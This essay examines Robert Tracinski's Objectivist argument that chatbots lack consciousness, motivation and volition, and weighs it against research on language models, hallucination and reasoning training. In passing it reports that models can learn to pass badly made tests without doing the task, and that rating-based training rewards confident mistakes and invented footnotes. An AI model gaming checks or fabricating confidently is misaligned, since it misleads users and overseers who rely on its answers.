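# Robert Tracinski's case that chatbots do not think or understand

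## Who Robert Tracinski is and what his argument starts from

Robert Tracinski is an American essayist and political commentator who argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, do not think or understand. He likes the technology and expects it to be very useful, but he denies that there is a mind in it. His argument starts from Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982), which holds that knowledge begins with perception of a real world and that thinking is a choice.

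He studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and has written and lectured for more than 25 years, mostly on politics. He writes a newsletter called The Tracinski Letter, edits Symposium, a journal of political liberalism, and has a column in Discourse magazine, according to The Atlas Society's *Robert Tracinski*, a profile by an organisation that promotes Rand's ideas. He also writes regularly about technology. In *Adapting to the Future with Robert Tracinski*, an undated podcast, Lewis referred listeners to Tracinski's work at Real Clear Future. Tracinski publishes another newsletter, *The Free Market Futurist*, from which The Atlas Society reposted *The Romance of Industry*, his warm review of the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His book in progress, *The Prophet of Causation*, is a guide to Rand's philosophy centred on cause and effect. It began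 as ten online lectures in 2023, and he posted the first five chapters between May and November 2024 in a newsletter of the same name. According to Reletter's *The Prophet of Causation*, a later entry in a newsletter directory, the draft is finished but the book is still unpublished.

### His writings on AI

Tracinski was speaking about automation before ChatGPT existed. On 7 December 2021 he led an online discussion for the Atlas Society, *Are the Robots Going to Take Our Jobs?* (2021), on whether machines threaten everyone's work, including office work. The central essay in his case, "Why the Robots Won't Eat Us", appeared in Discourse by mid-February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. Podcast hosts Schofield and Lindeskog (2023) discussed the essay's main points with him one at a time in *Robert Tracinski on Causation, Robots, and AI*, which they recorded on 17 February and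 released three days later.

Tracinski returned to the subject on 8 September 2024, when he posted "A Causality Walk for Consciousness", the third chapter of his book. On 23 September the Atlas Society reposted *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024), a piece from The Tracinski Letter that begins from that chapter. Most of the piece is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Leverage Research, a group that Tracinski describes as a cult. In the paragraph or so about AI itself, he blames both the fear of superintelligent machines and the excitement about them on representationalism, the view that the mind is aware of inner images or data and not of the world. He refers readers to the 2023 essay for the argument itself, so he evidently saw no need to revise it.

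This account of Tracinski's argument draws on his essay *The AI Doomsday Cult* and, much more, on the interview in which he restates it. He speaks loosely in places, and software produced the transcript, which renders "Ayn Rand" as "Iron rand", so the general meaning of a passage is more reliable than its exact wording.

### What he takes from Rand

Rand's theory of knowledge starts with the senses. Suppose a small child is learning the concept "table", an example Rand used in *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*. The child has seen the kitchen table, a low one by the sofa and a round one at her grandmother's. Compared with the chairs and beds in the same rooms, the tables look alike because each has a flat, level top on a support, and people put smaller things on it. She then leaves out the measurements. A table must have some height and some number of legs, but both can vary within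 wide limits. The word "table" lets her treat the result as a single unit, and it applies to every table, including those nobody has built yet.

Further concepts build on the first ones. "Furniture" groups tables with chairs and beds, and "property" and "justice" are many more steps removed from anything a child can point to. Rand requires that a person be able to trace each step back to things that someone perceived. Objectivists call thinking "floating" when its steps are not connected to perception, and Tracinski accuses members of the online "Rationalist" community of trusting "a floating chain of deductions".

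This theory leads quickly to a verdict on AI. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) has her argue that the mind forms concepts from what it perceives, so a machine, which perceives nothing, cannot form them. Neither Rand nor Tracinski wrote those lines, but they show that the verdict depends mainly on the premise that machines perceive nothing. Someone who accepts everything about the child and the tables can still ask what counts as perceiving.

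Tracinski also has a rule about method, which he applies to the problem of universals, the puzzle of how one general word can truly apply to many particular things. Philosophers have argued over it since Plato, and he has little patience with how they go about it. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that people plainly do generalise and have reshaped the world by doing so. The philosopher's job, he said, is to find out how they manage it, not to collect reasons why perhaps they can't. The rule is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for his own case. If a program plainly does some piece of intellectual work, then by the same rule he should explain how it does so before arguing that it could not. He could answer that the work really belongs to the people who wrote the text the program learned from, but then he would have to explain where their work stops.

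The second idea is Rand's view that reason is the human means of staying alive. A plant turns toward the light automatically, and an animal gets by on its senses and instincts, but a human being has to find out what is edible, how to grow it and how to keep a roof up, and can get any of these wrong. Tracinski's course extends this idea to the whole of her philosophy. He explains ethics as the study of which actions will in fact bring about the life a person wants. He bases individual rights on cause and effect too, because people need freedom in order to produce what they live on. He likewise calls consciousness a biological function and says that "you need to think in order to live". The child who climbs on a table, for example, could be hurt if it doesn't hold her.

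Rand also held that perception is automatic but reasoning is a choice. With her eyes open, the child sees the table whether she wants to or not. Working out whether an upturned crate is a table takes effort, and she can make the effort, put it off, or settle for the first answer that comes to her. Rand held that this choice, to focus one's mind or let it drift, is the root of free will, and that all other choices depend on it.

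Tracinski argues that a universe ruled by cause and effect leaves room for free choice, because a choice is itself one of the causes. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that in such a universe other causes must determine a person's choices. His answer relies on Rand's view that causation is things acting according to their natures, and that human beings by nature choose. A determinist, who thinks that earlier events fix every later one, will ask what caused the choice. Rand's answer is that nothing further causes the decision to focus, which is the very point the determinist disputes. Anyone who uses volition to separate people from machines first has to deal with this old dispute about whether people choose freely.

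### How a language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the opening "She set the plates on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To use made-up numbers, it might assign 0.72 to "table", 0.11 to "counter", 0.05 to "shelf" and 0.02 to "floor", with thousands of other tokens sharing the remaining 0.10. To write, the program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. It generates a whole essay by repeating these steps.

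The probabilities come from training, not from hand-written rules about plates or tables. Engineers run the model over a vast amount of text and compare its prediction at each point with the token that came next. A standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the sentence ended in "table", the penalty is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. If it ended in "floor", the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

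emptywheel's *What We Talk About When We Talk About AI (Part one)*, a blog explainer, uses prediction to account for a chatbot that suggested using glue to keep the toppings on a pizza. Reddit users had made the joke, the words kept turning up together, and the program's task was to find a likely next word, not to make a pizza. As a warning about errors this is fair. As a description of the mechanism it is too simple, because a bare tally of which words keep company would not get a program far. Almost any sentence of twenty words is one that nobody has written before, so to predict well the model has to pick up patterns that carry over to new cases: grammar, styles of argument, what plates are usually for. Whether any of those patterns amounts to a concept is a large part of what Tracinski and his critics disagree about.

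A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one method, human raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a is 2 and b is 1, the probability is about 0.73. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This makes it far more helpful, but it rewards whatever raters approve of, which can include confident mistakes.

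Another method uses tasks with answers that a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known solution, or at a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The result doesn't have to convince a rater, but a model can sometimes learn to pass a badly made test without doing the task.

The ChatGPT that Tracinski discussed in February 2023 was trained through text prediction and human ratings. It replied straight away, without working anything out first, and it knew little about anything after its training text ended. Skeptic printed an exchange from 18 July 2023 in which a version of ChatGPT, asked for the date, gave 8 November 2021. Training on checkable tasks became central later, with the reasoning models that spread from the end of 2024. These models write out intermediate steps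 before they answer, and they often drop one approach and try another along the way. By late 2026 the leading systems also work as agents that search the web, run programs, read the error messages and change their plan, sometimes for hours. They are still based on text prediction, but they now act on things outside themselves and get results back.

### The argument in outline

Tracinski told Schofield and Lindeskog that humans have three things that machines lack: consciousness, motivation and volition. Each draws on an idea he takes from Rand. By consciousness he means the direct contact with the world that a person gets by moving around in it and observing, which in his view is where concepts come from. Motivation is the stake that a living thing has in being right. Volition here means the ability to stop partway through a line of thought and reject it. He concludes from the lack of all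 three that chatbots and their successors will be powerful tools, but will not become independent intelligences or rebel against their users.

Tracinski's claim is about machines in general, not just the software of early 2023. He says machines "really can't have" these things "by their very nature", so a more capable model does not by itself refute him. A critic has to show either that some machine has one of the three, or that machines without them can still do the work he thought required them.

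## Observing the world and being fed data

Tracinski's first argument is about where knowledge comes from. He said that humans observe things, while machines "are fed data". People walk around in the world, look at things and handle them. ChatGPT, as he described it to Schofield and Lindeskog, is a program on a server that has only the data its programmers chose to give it. In his view, such a machine can learn that one pattern of data resembles another, but it does not grasp what the patterns stand for.

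### The program that names birds

Tracinski's example is a program that recognises kinds of birds. Researchers gather thousands of photographs, sort them and label each one with its species. Training adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. Given a new photograph, it produces the label that went with similar ones. This works only because the people who labelled the photographs could already tell the species apart.

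The example supports Tracinski's case better than he shows. A birdwatcher who isn't sure what she has seen can walk around the tree, wait for the bird to sing, or come back tomorrow, but the program has only the picture. If most of the duck photographs show water, the program may come to treat water as a sign of ducks, and it will keep doing so until somebody adds photographs of ducks on land.

But Tracinski called observing and being fed data radically different ways "of having a connection to the world", which concedes that the program has some connection. To conclude that it grasps nothing, he also needs the premise that only first-hand observation produces concepts. Rand's account of the child and the tables describes one way to form a concept but doesn't show that it is the only way.

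### Learning from unlabelled text

Unlike the bird program, ChatGPT first learns from a huge body of text that nobody has to label, because the next word in the text is always the right answer. Communications of the ACM explains that the "pre-trained" in ChatGPT's full name, Generative Pre-trained Transformer, refers to this text. The human raters come in only later.

This correction helps his critics because the categories no longer come from the researchers. A model trained on text comes to treat robins like wrens in some respects and like aeroplanes in others, without a label for either grouping, which is closer to the child with her tables than the bird program gets. But the correction also helps Tracinski, because text is further removed from the world than photographs are. A photograph of a robin records light that bounced off the bird, while a sentence about a robin comes from a person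 who looked at one, or who read something by somebody who did.

So the argument survives, but as a claim that the machine's contact with the world is second-hand. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend a similar claim in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents, and describe them as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. Put that way, a chatbot can give you genuine knowledge about robins, but the knowledge belongs to the birdwatchers who observed them.

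Much human knowledge is also second-hand, which is a difficulty for Tracinski's argument. In the same interview he digressed on the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, with its elected king and early legislature. That state disappeared in 1795, so he has never observed it. He could reasonably reply that he has seen people vote, argue and give orders, and can build "elected monarch" out of concepts that go back to such things, as Rand's theory requires. He can therefore connect what he reads to things he has observed, which a model trained on text alone cannot do.

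How much contact with the world understanding requires is partly a question for experiment. In 2021, *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, reported that people blind from birth were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, yet reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants had touch, hearing and a lifetime of moving about, so they are not comparable to a machine with no senses. But they had learned to reason about colours without seeing any, which a strict version of the argument from contact would rule out.

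### Representationalism

In 2024 Tracinski explained why he blamed representationalism for so much of the fear and excitement about AI. He argued that if consciousness is only images or data on "a kind of internal video screen", a chatbot that takes in enough text from the internet might well be conscious. He considered this implausible if consciousness requires direct and independent contact with the world.

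He may be right about some of the people he has in mind, but he offers no evidence about how they came to their views, and a belief with a bad origin can still be true. More importantly, someone can think machines could understand without being a representationalist. In *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a February 2024 essay in Nonzero, the American writer Robert Wright gives a definition of understanding that doesn't require representationalism. He says a system understands if it processes information with structures that function like the ones human brains use when people understand. He treats whether the system also has experiences as a separate question, which he thinks nobody may ever be able to settle.

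*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) similarly distinguishes the structure of a meaning from the conscious experience of it, and argues that genuine understanding does not require the experience. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of AI cognition, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for machine minds without using Wright's definition. They deny being functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. A reader can accept any of these positions and still think that people perceive the world directly.

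Tracinski rejects the claim that a mind is aware only of its own inner states. He can hardly reject the claim, easily confused with that one, that a mind has inner states that carry information about things, since eyes and brains plainly process signals. Rand's view was that a person perceives the table itself by means of this processing.

A critic can then say the same of a computer with a camera. Light from the table reaches the sensor, the computer processes the signal, and the device as a whole detects the table. Tracinski needs to identify a difference between the child and the device that explains why processing puts the child in touch with the table but cuts the machine off from it. It isn't enough to say that the machine only gets data, because a brain only gets nerve impulses, and Tracinski refuses to conclude from this that people watch an inner screen.

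### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room, receiving questions written in Chinese, a language he did not know. A rule book told him which symbols to send back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he received. The rules were so good that Chinese speakers outside thought the replies came from a fluent speaker, yet Searle understood none of the Chinese. He said that a computer running a program is in the same position.

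The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but cannot make it really understand. The broad one is that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Tracinski, who calls consciousness a biological function, reaches much the same broad conclusion without relying on the Chinese room thought experiment.

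Wright thinks language models have defeated Searle's argument. Searle's rule book connects symbols only with other symbols, whereas a language model places words in what Wright's Nonzero essay calls a semantic space. His simplified example has two dimensions, deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake sits at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distance from rattlesnake to scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and to tiger √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, so on this map the rattlesnake is closer in meaning to the scorpion. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and the positions are set by training rather than entered by a programmer.

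A defender of Searle will say that this still only relates words to other words, like a dictionary in a language you cannot read. Wright anticipates the objection and points to models that accept images. Someone can aim a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer and suggestions for dessert. Such a model connects the word with the fruit as well as with other words.

The apple example is a good reply to Tracinski's version of the argument, which relies on the lack of any link to things. It is weaker against Searle's version than Wright supposes. Searle could put all the model's numbers in the rule book, including the ones that encode the camera's picture, and do the multiplications by hand. The work would take longer than a lifetime, and doing it would not teach him Chinese. Wright would have to say that the whole arrangement of man, book and numbers understands even though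 the man does not. Philosophers were already making and disputing that reply decades before ChatGPT.

One reader of Nonzero complained that calling the map "semantic" merely labels it. Someone, apparently Wright, replied that Searle had made representing meaning a requirement for understanding, that language models meet this requirement, and that it is one of several elements of understanding. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the announcement that the argument is dead.

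### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give Tracinski's conclusion its most careful support in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

They defend the first premise with a woman called Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about the equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false, and it can only be false if "bat" meant what she intended it to mean. Intentions also decide which version of English a person is speaking, and so whether "There is something in the boot" is about a car, as in British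 English, or footwear, as in Canadian English. If a program has no intentions, nothing determines what its sentence means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument differs slightly from Tracinski's. They grant that a person can use the name "Aristotle" competently without any causal contact with Aristotle, and they distinguish their point about intention from the older one that models have never encountered a bat. Contact still matters to their second premise, which they support partly by saying that models learn from text alone and so have no information about the things words refer to. That was a fair description of the first ChatGPT, but it does not fit a model that is also trained on pictures.

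The first premise does not depend on the training and is harder to refute. A critic could say that when a chatbot writes a paragraph about caves and then "bat", the model's internal state already picks out the animal, and that this state functions as an intention. Whether that is enough is the same disagreement about definitions. Both sides can still agree that the output is useful. According to the paper, people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from sentences that, strictly speaking, mean nothing. Tracinski, who wants chatbots to be good tools, could happily accept that.

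### Testing for concepts

If models lack concepts, their behavior should show it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for such evidence, starting from why exams work on people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly in the same way. Because human mistakes follow such patterns, a few good questions can reveal whether a person has the concept.

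"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it fits the concept and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that any human whose answers match f* on S must match it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if its interpretation matches f* on every question in S but not everywhere. Such a model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but it does not have the concept.

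The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under set conditions and at editing one so that it did or did not fit the concept. They misjudged whether a given example fitted about 27% of the time. The study reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the raw figure so that pure guessing scores 1. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that they did not rhyme.

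This evidence helps Tracinski's case, because a definition that its owner cannot apply is very like what Objectivists mean by a floating idea. But the study's claim that people do not fail like this is weakly supported. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but no scores from people who took the same tests. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel, and some of the questions required spotting it in roughly that kind of account.

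The models also differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time when producing examples, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. In another test, each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in 2% of cases or fewer, although both still made many errors when they graded their own answers to exam-style questions. All these systems date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations behind the best of December 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. If the rates have fallen since, with no change in how models get information about the world, then lack of contact with the world did not cause the failures.

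Cappelen and Dever would give the failures little weight in any case. They describe a "performance–existence fallacy", which is to conclude from bad performance that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have minds. The point is fair, but it is not enough to dismiss the Potemkin result, which concerns a particular combination of right and wrong answers rather than error alone.

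Cappelen and Dever's other complaint applies more closely to Tracinski. They say sceptics go from "this system matches patterns" to "this system just matches patterns", which is like concluding that Michael Jordan is nothing but a basketball player because he is a basketball player. Their own case starts from what they consider an everyday observation, that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then work out what else must be true of something that understands questions. Tracinski follows the same rule, starting from observation, when he discusses the problem of universals. But he would deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT understanding a question, as opposed to answering it.

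In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". They also found a middle step, in which a pattern of internal activity corresponding to Texas combined with another pattern for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

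That swap is hard to reconcile with the bird program. The Texas pattern behaves like a component with a specific function, since the researchers could replace it with another and get the answer that matched the new one. Children use the idea of a state in much the same way when they do this puzzle. However, the researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Cappelen and Dever believe in machine minds, but they argue that this kind of research cannot reveal a model's mental states at all. The experiment also doesn't address whether the model has contact with the world. The pattern connects "Texas" to Dallas, Austin and many other words, and it is connected to the actual place through the people who wrote those words.

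### When the machine acts and sees the result

Tracinski said in February 2023 that a program has only the data its programmers have decided to feed it. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which he mentioned alongside this claim, was already searching the web and reading pages that nobody at Microsoft had picked out. Agents fit his description even less. Suppose an agent has to repair some software. It changes a line and runs the program, which stops with a message that a file is missing. The agent lists the folder, finds the file under another name, corrects the reference and runs the program again. No programmer chose that error message as training data. It appeared because of what the agent did, and a different action could have led to a different message.

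Tracinski says people act in the world and observe what happens, and the agent does this on a small scale. He could object that the agent works with files, not lions, but files are as real as lions, and agents with cameras and robot arms can handle physical objects. He could also object that the results reach the agent only as data, through tools that people built, but what people observe also reaches their brains as nerve impulses.

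He has a better answer, based on how agents learn. In Rand's account, a child forms the concept "table" from the tables she encounters. An agent usually starts with its concepts already in place and applies them, and after the job the model's internal numbers are unchanged by the missing file. The agent may keep notes, but its concept of a file does not change. This answer is somewhat weaker when developers train models on the outcomes of the models' own attempts, because those outcomes do change the numbers. It also describes how companies currently build these systems, while Tracinski's claim is about what machines lack "by their very nature".

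To defend such a strong claim, Tracinski has to say that direct contact with the world depends on more than where the data come from. In the interview, he explains that people have this contact partly because they move through the world in pursuit of goals and needs. A robot's camera can record a cliff edge, but the robot has no life to lose by going over it. If that difference is what matters, better sensors will never give a robot direct contact with the world, and his first argument depends on his second.

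## Needing to be right and being able to say no

Tracinski's second argument, from motivation, is that a living being must get reality right or die, while a computer loses nothing by being wrong. A person who misjudges their surroundings can walk off a cliff or run into a lion. In modern life, he told Schofield and Lindeskog, the mistake may be falling for a Ponzi scheme or voting for a dictator. But it makes no difference to a computer whether it correctly identifies the bird in the photograph, or even whether it is running.

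Tracinski also argues that motivation is part of thinking. It leads a person to connect some ideas and not others, and to care whether the result is true. He acknowledges that "motivated reasoning" usually means the vice of arguing towards a conclusion one is already loyal to, but replies that in a larger sense all reasoning is motivated, because people need the truth in order to live. The vice is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows. The investor in the Ponzi scheme has plenty to lose and still gets it wrong, and a party loyalist may lose more by changing his mind than by staying mistaken. A stake in one's own survival improves thinking mainly where errors quickly harm the person who made them, as they do when someone misjudges a lion but usually not when someone misjudges a candidate.

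Margaret Boden, in *Robot says*, reaches a similar view without relying on Rand. She holds that AI will not become all-powerful because computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, however clever they get. Tracinski goes further and thinks AI makes mistakes because it lacks needs, a claim his critics can test.

### Why chatbots invent footnotes

His evidence is that ChatGPT made up facts and supplied footnotes to nonexistent articles in nonexistent books. He said its makers had programmed it to give "a convincing sounding answer" and not a right one. "Programmed" is the wrong word, since nobody wrote a rule to that effect, but his explanation fits the effect of training on human ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training partly teaches a chatbot to sound sure.

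In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also find an earlier cause. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

A model can learn spelling from text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The paper estimates how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to gauge how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

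Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general link between how often a model writes errors and how well it can tell valid statements from errors. Their proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort a set of statements, half of them valid and half errors. Apart from some correction terms that are usually small, the model's rate of writing errors is at least twice its rate of missorting. A model that missorts 10% of the statements should therefore write errors at least 20% of the time. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

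That explains the errors but not the confidence, since a model could answer "I don't know". The paper attributes the confidence to the tests developers use to compare their models. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model, like a student taking such an exam, would do better to guess.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and errors and abstentions both earn 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so it is better than abstaining. If each error instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. With that penalty, guessing is better only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The deduction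 is 3 points for a threshold of 0.75 (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula) and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

In both this explanation and Tracinski's, the training rewarded something other than truth. Kalai and colleagues even remark that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", which is a milder version of the lion. The two accounts differ over the cure, because Kalai and colleagues expect a new marking scheme to help a good deal, but it shouldn't help much if chatbots make things up because they have no life to lose.

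### Current rates

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4, although a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

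OpenAI does not say that a new marking scheme produced the improvement, so the comparison doesn't prove the paper's theory. It is still a problem for Tracinski's case, because errors fell by about two-thirds between two machines, neither of which had anything at stake. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the change either. *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than its GPT-4o models did, perhaps because reasoning helped them detect when they lacked the answer. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it hardly ever declined.

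The best rates in late 2026 are much lower, though they are measured differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The same formula would give o4-mini 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33% on SimpleQA, but the questions are different, so the comparison is rough.

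A low rate does not mean that a model gets many questions right. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is only 46. It must therefore have got about 22% of all the questions wrong, or roughly two-thirds of those it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it got fewer questions right than Claude but gave a wrong answer instead of declining far less often.

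Researchers disagree about whether the hallucination rate can reach zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program that answers from a small database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the proof by Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the truth.

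### Whether a penalty is a stake

A penalty set in training might supply the stake that Tracinski says is missing, or it might only imitate one. The model loses nothing in the ordinary sense, because a lost point is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust other numbers, and there are no more points to lose once training ends. When the finished model declines to answer, it does so because of penalties on earlier versions of itself, so Tracinski can fairly say it still has no reason of its own to be right.

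Much human caution has a similar history, though. Someone who freezes at a rustle in the grass has probably never met a lion, and the deaths that shaped the reflex happened to other people long ago. The living person also has a life that could end today, but it isn't obvious how much that affects ordinary thinking. Most people asked for a stranger's birthday will say they don't know, even though a wrong answer wouldn't endanger their lives.

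So a penalty can at least partly replace the threat of the lion in correcting the fault Tracinski pointed to. But we can't tell from a hallucination rate whether being right then matters to the machine.

### The stone and the conspiracy theorist

Tracinski's third argument is from volition. A person can follow a plausible idea for a while, notice that it doesn't make sense, and drop it. This ability is the "power of no". Tracinski thinks ChatGPT lacks it, like a stone rolling downhill that goes wherever the bumps send it. Given the wrong prompt, he argues, ChatGPT will "go off the rails and keep going", partly because it has no motivation to be right and partly because it has no choice about where it goes.

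This was a fair description of the chatbots of early 2023. A program that writes one token at a time and cannot delete any tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, including its mistakes. If the first line of an answer is false, the second is likely to be a defence of it.

Tracinski compares chatbots to conspiracy theorists, who follow a trail of clues to the Freemasons and the Illuminati and never stop to test it against reality. He says such people have abandoned the power to say no, and that in schizophrenia something has physically broken that power.

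Neither comparison helps Tracinski much. By his own account, conspiracy theorists have free will, yet they reason like the runaway chatbot, so continuing without correcting errors can't show that a thinker lacks volition. And if brain damage can take the ability away, some mechanism in the brain supplies at least part of it, and an engineer could try to build one that does the same job. Tracinski might reply that the mechanism is only the means by which a person chooses, but he would still have to show that it couldn't work without the choosing.

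The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a similar ability. Commonweal quotes him as wanting to lead a machine into temptation "and have it say, 'No.'" He means that the machine would treat its own intention as evidence and reason from it. Pearl knew of no machine that could do this when he wrote, but he saw it as something to build, while Tracinski says machines can never have volition.

### Models that go back

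The best-documented test of the stone comparison came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of the training. The researchers gave a first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of careful reasoning. They gave it problems with checkable answers and used simple rules to reward it for correct final answers and for following the required layout.

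The model made a batch of attempts at each problem, and the training compared each attempt with the rest of its batch. Each attempt's score was (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, m is the batch's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, leaving layout aside, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training strengthens or weakens the steps in each attempt according to its score.

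That formula has no term for checking. Yet as training went on, R1-Zero's working grew longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek's paper gives one example in which the model stops partway through an algebra problem to re-examine it. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

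Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers straight away, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it replied 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and arrived at 1.

A model can write "wait" and then change nothing, and the steps it writes may not show how it reached the answer. The rise in the score is therefore better evidence of self-correction than such phrases are. DeepSeek's results also come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They don't show that a model will give up an attractive wrong idea when there is no answer key, as with conspiracy theories.

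Tracinski's claim that a chatbot which has gone wrong can't really correct itself is no longer true in general, because training has made chatbots more likely to go back and correct a mistake. This doesn't refute his claim that the machine does not choose, since he can reply that the engineers have only changed which continuations are likely. Rand held that the decision to focus has no further cause, and on that view no trained machine could count as choosing, however well it reasoned.

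Falling back on this claim weakens his argument, however. He had defended volition as crucial for keeping a chain of reasoning connected to reality. If a machine gets a good part of that benefit without choosing, then we can no longer use the claim that it does not choose to predict what it will be unable to do.

### Consciousness as a property of life

Tracinski's best scientific ally on the claim about nature is the neuroscientist Anil Seth. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an English-language essay, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Seth uses "consciousness" to mean experience, such as the blueness of the sky on a clear day, whereas Tracinski uses it to mean contact with the world, but both root it in biology.

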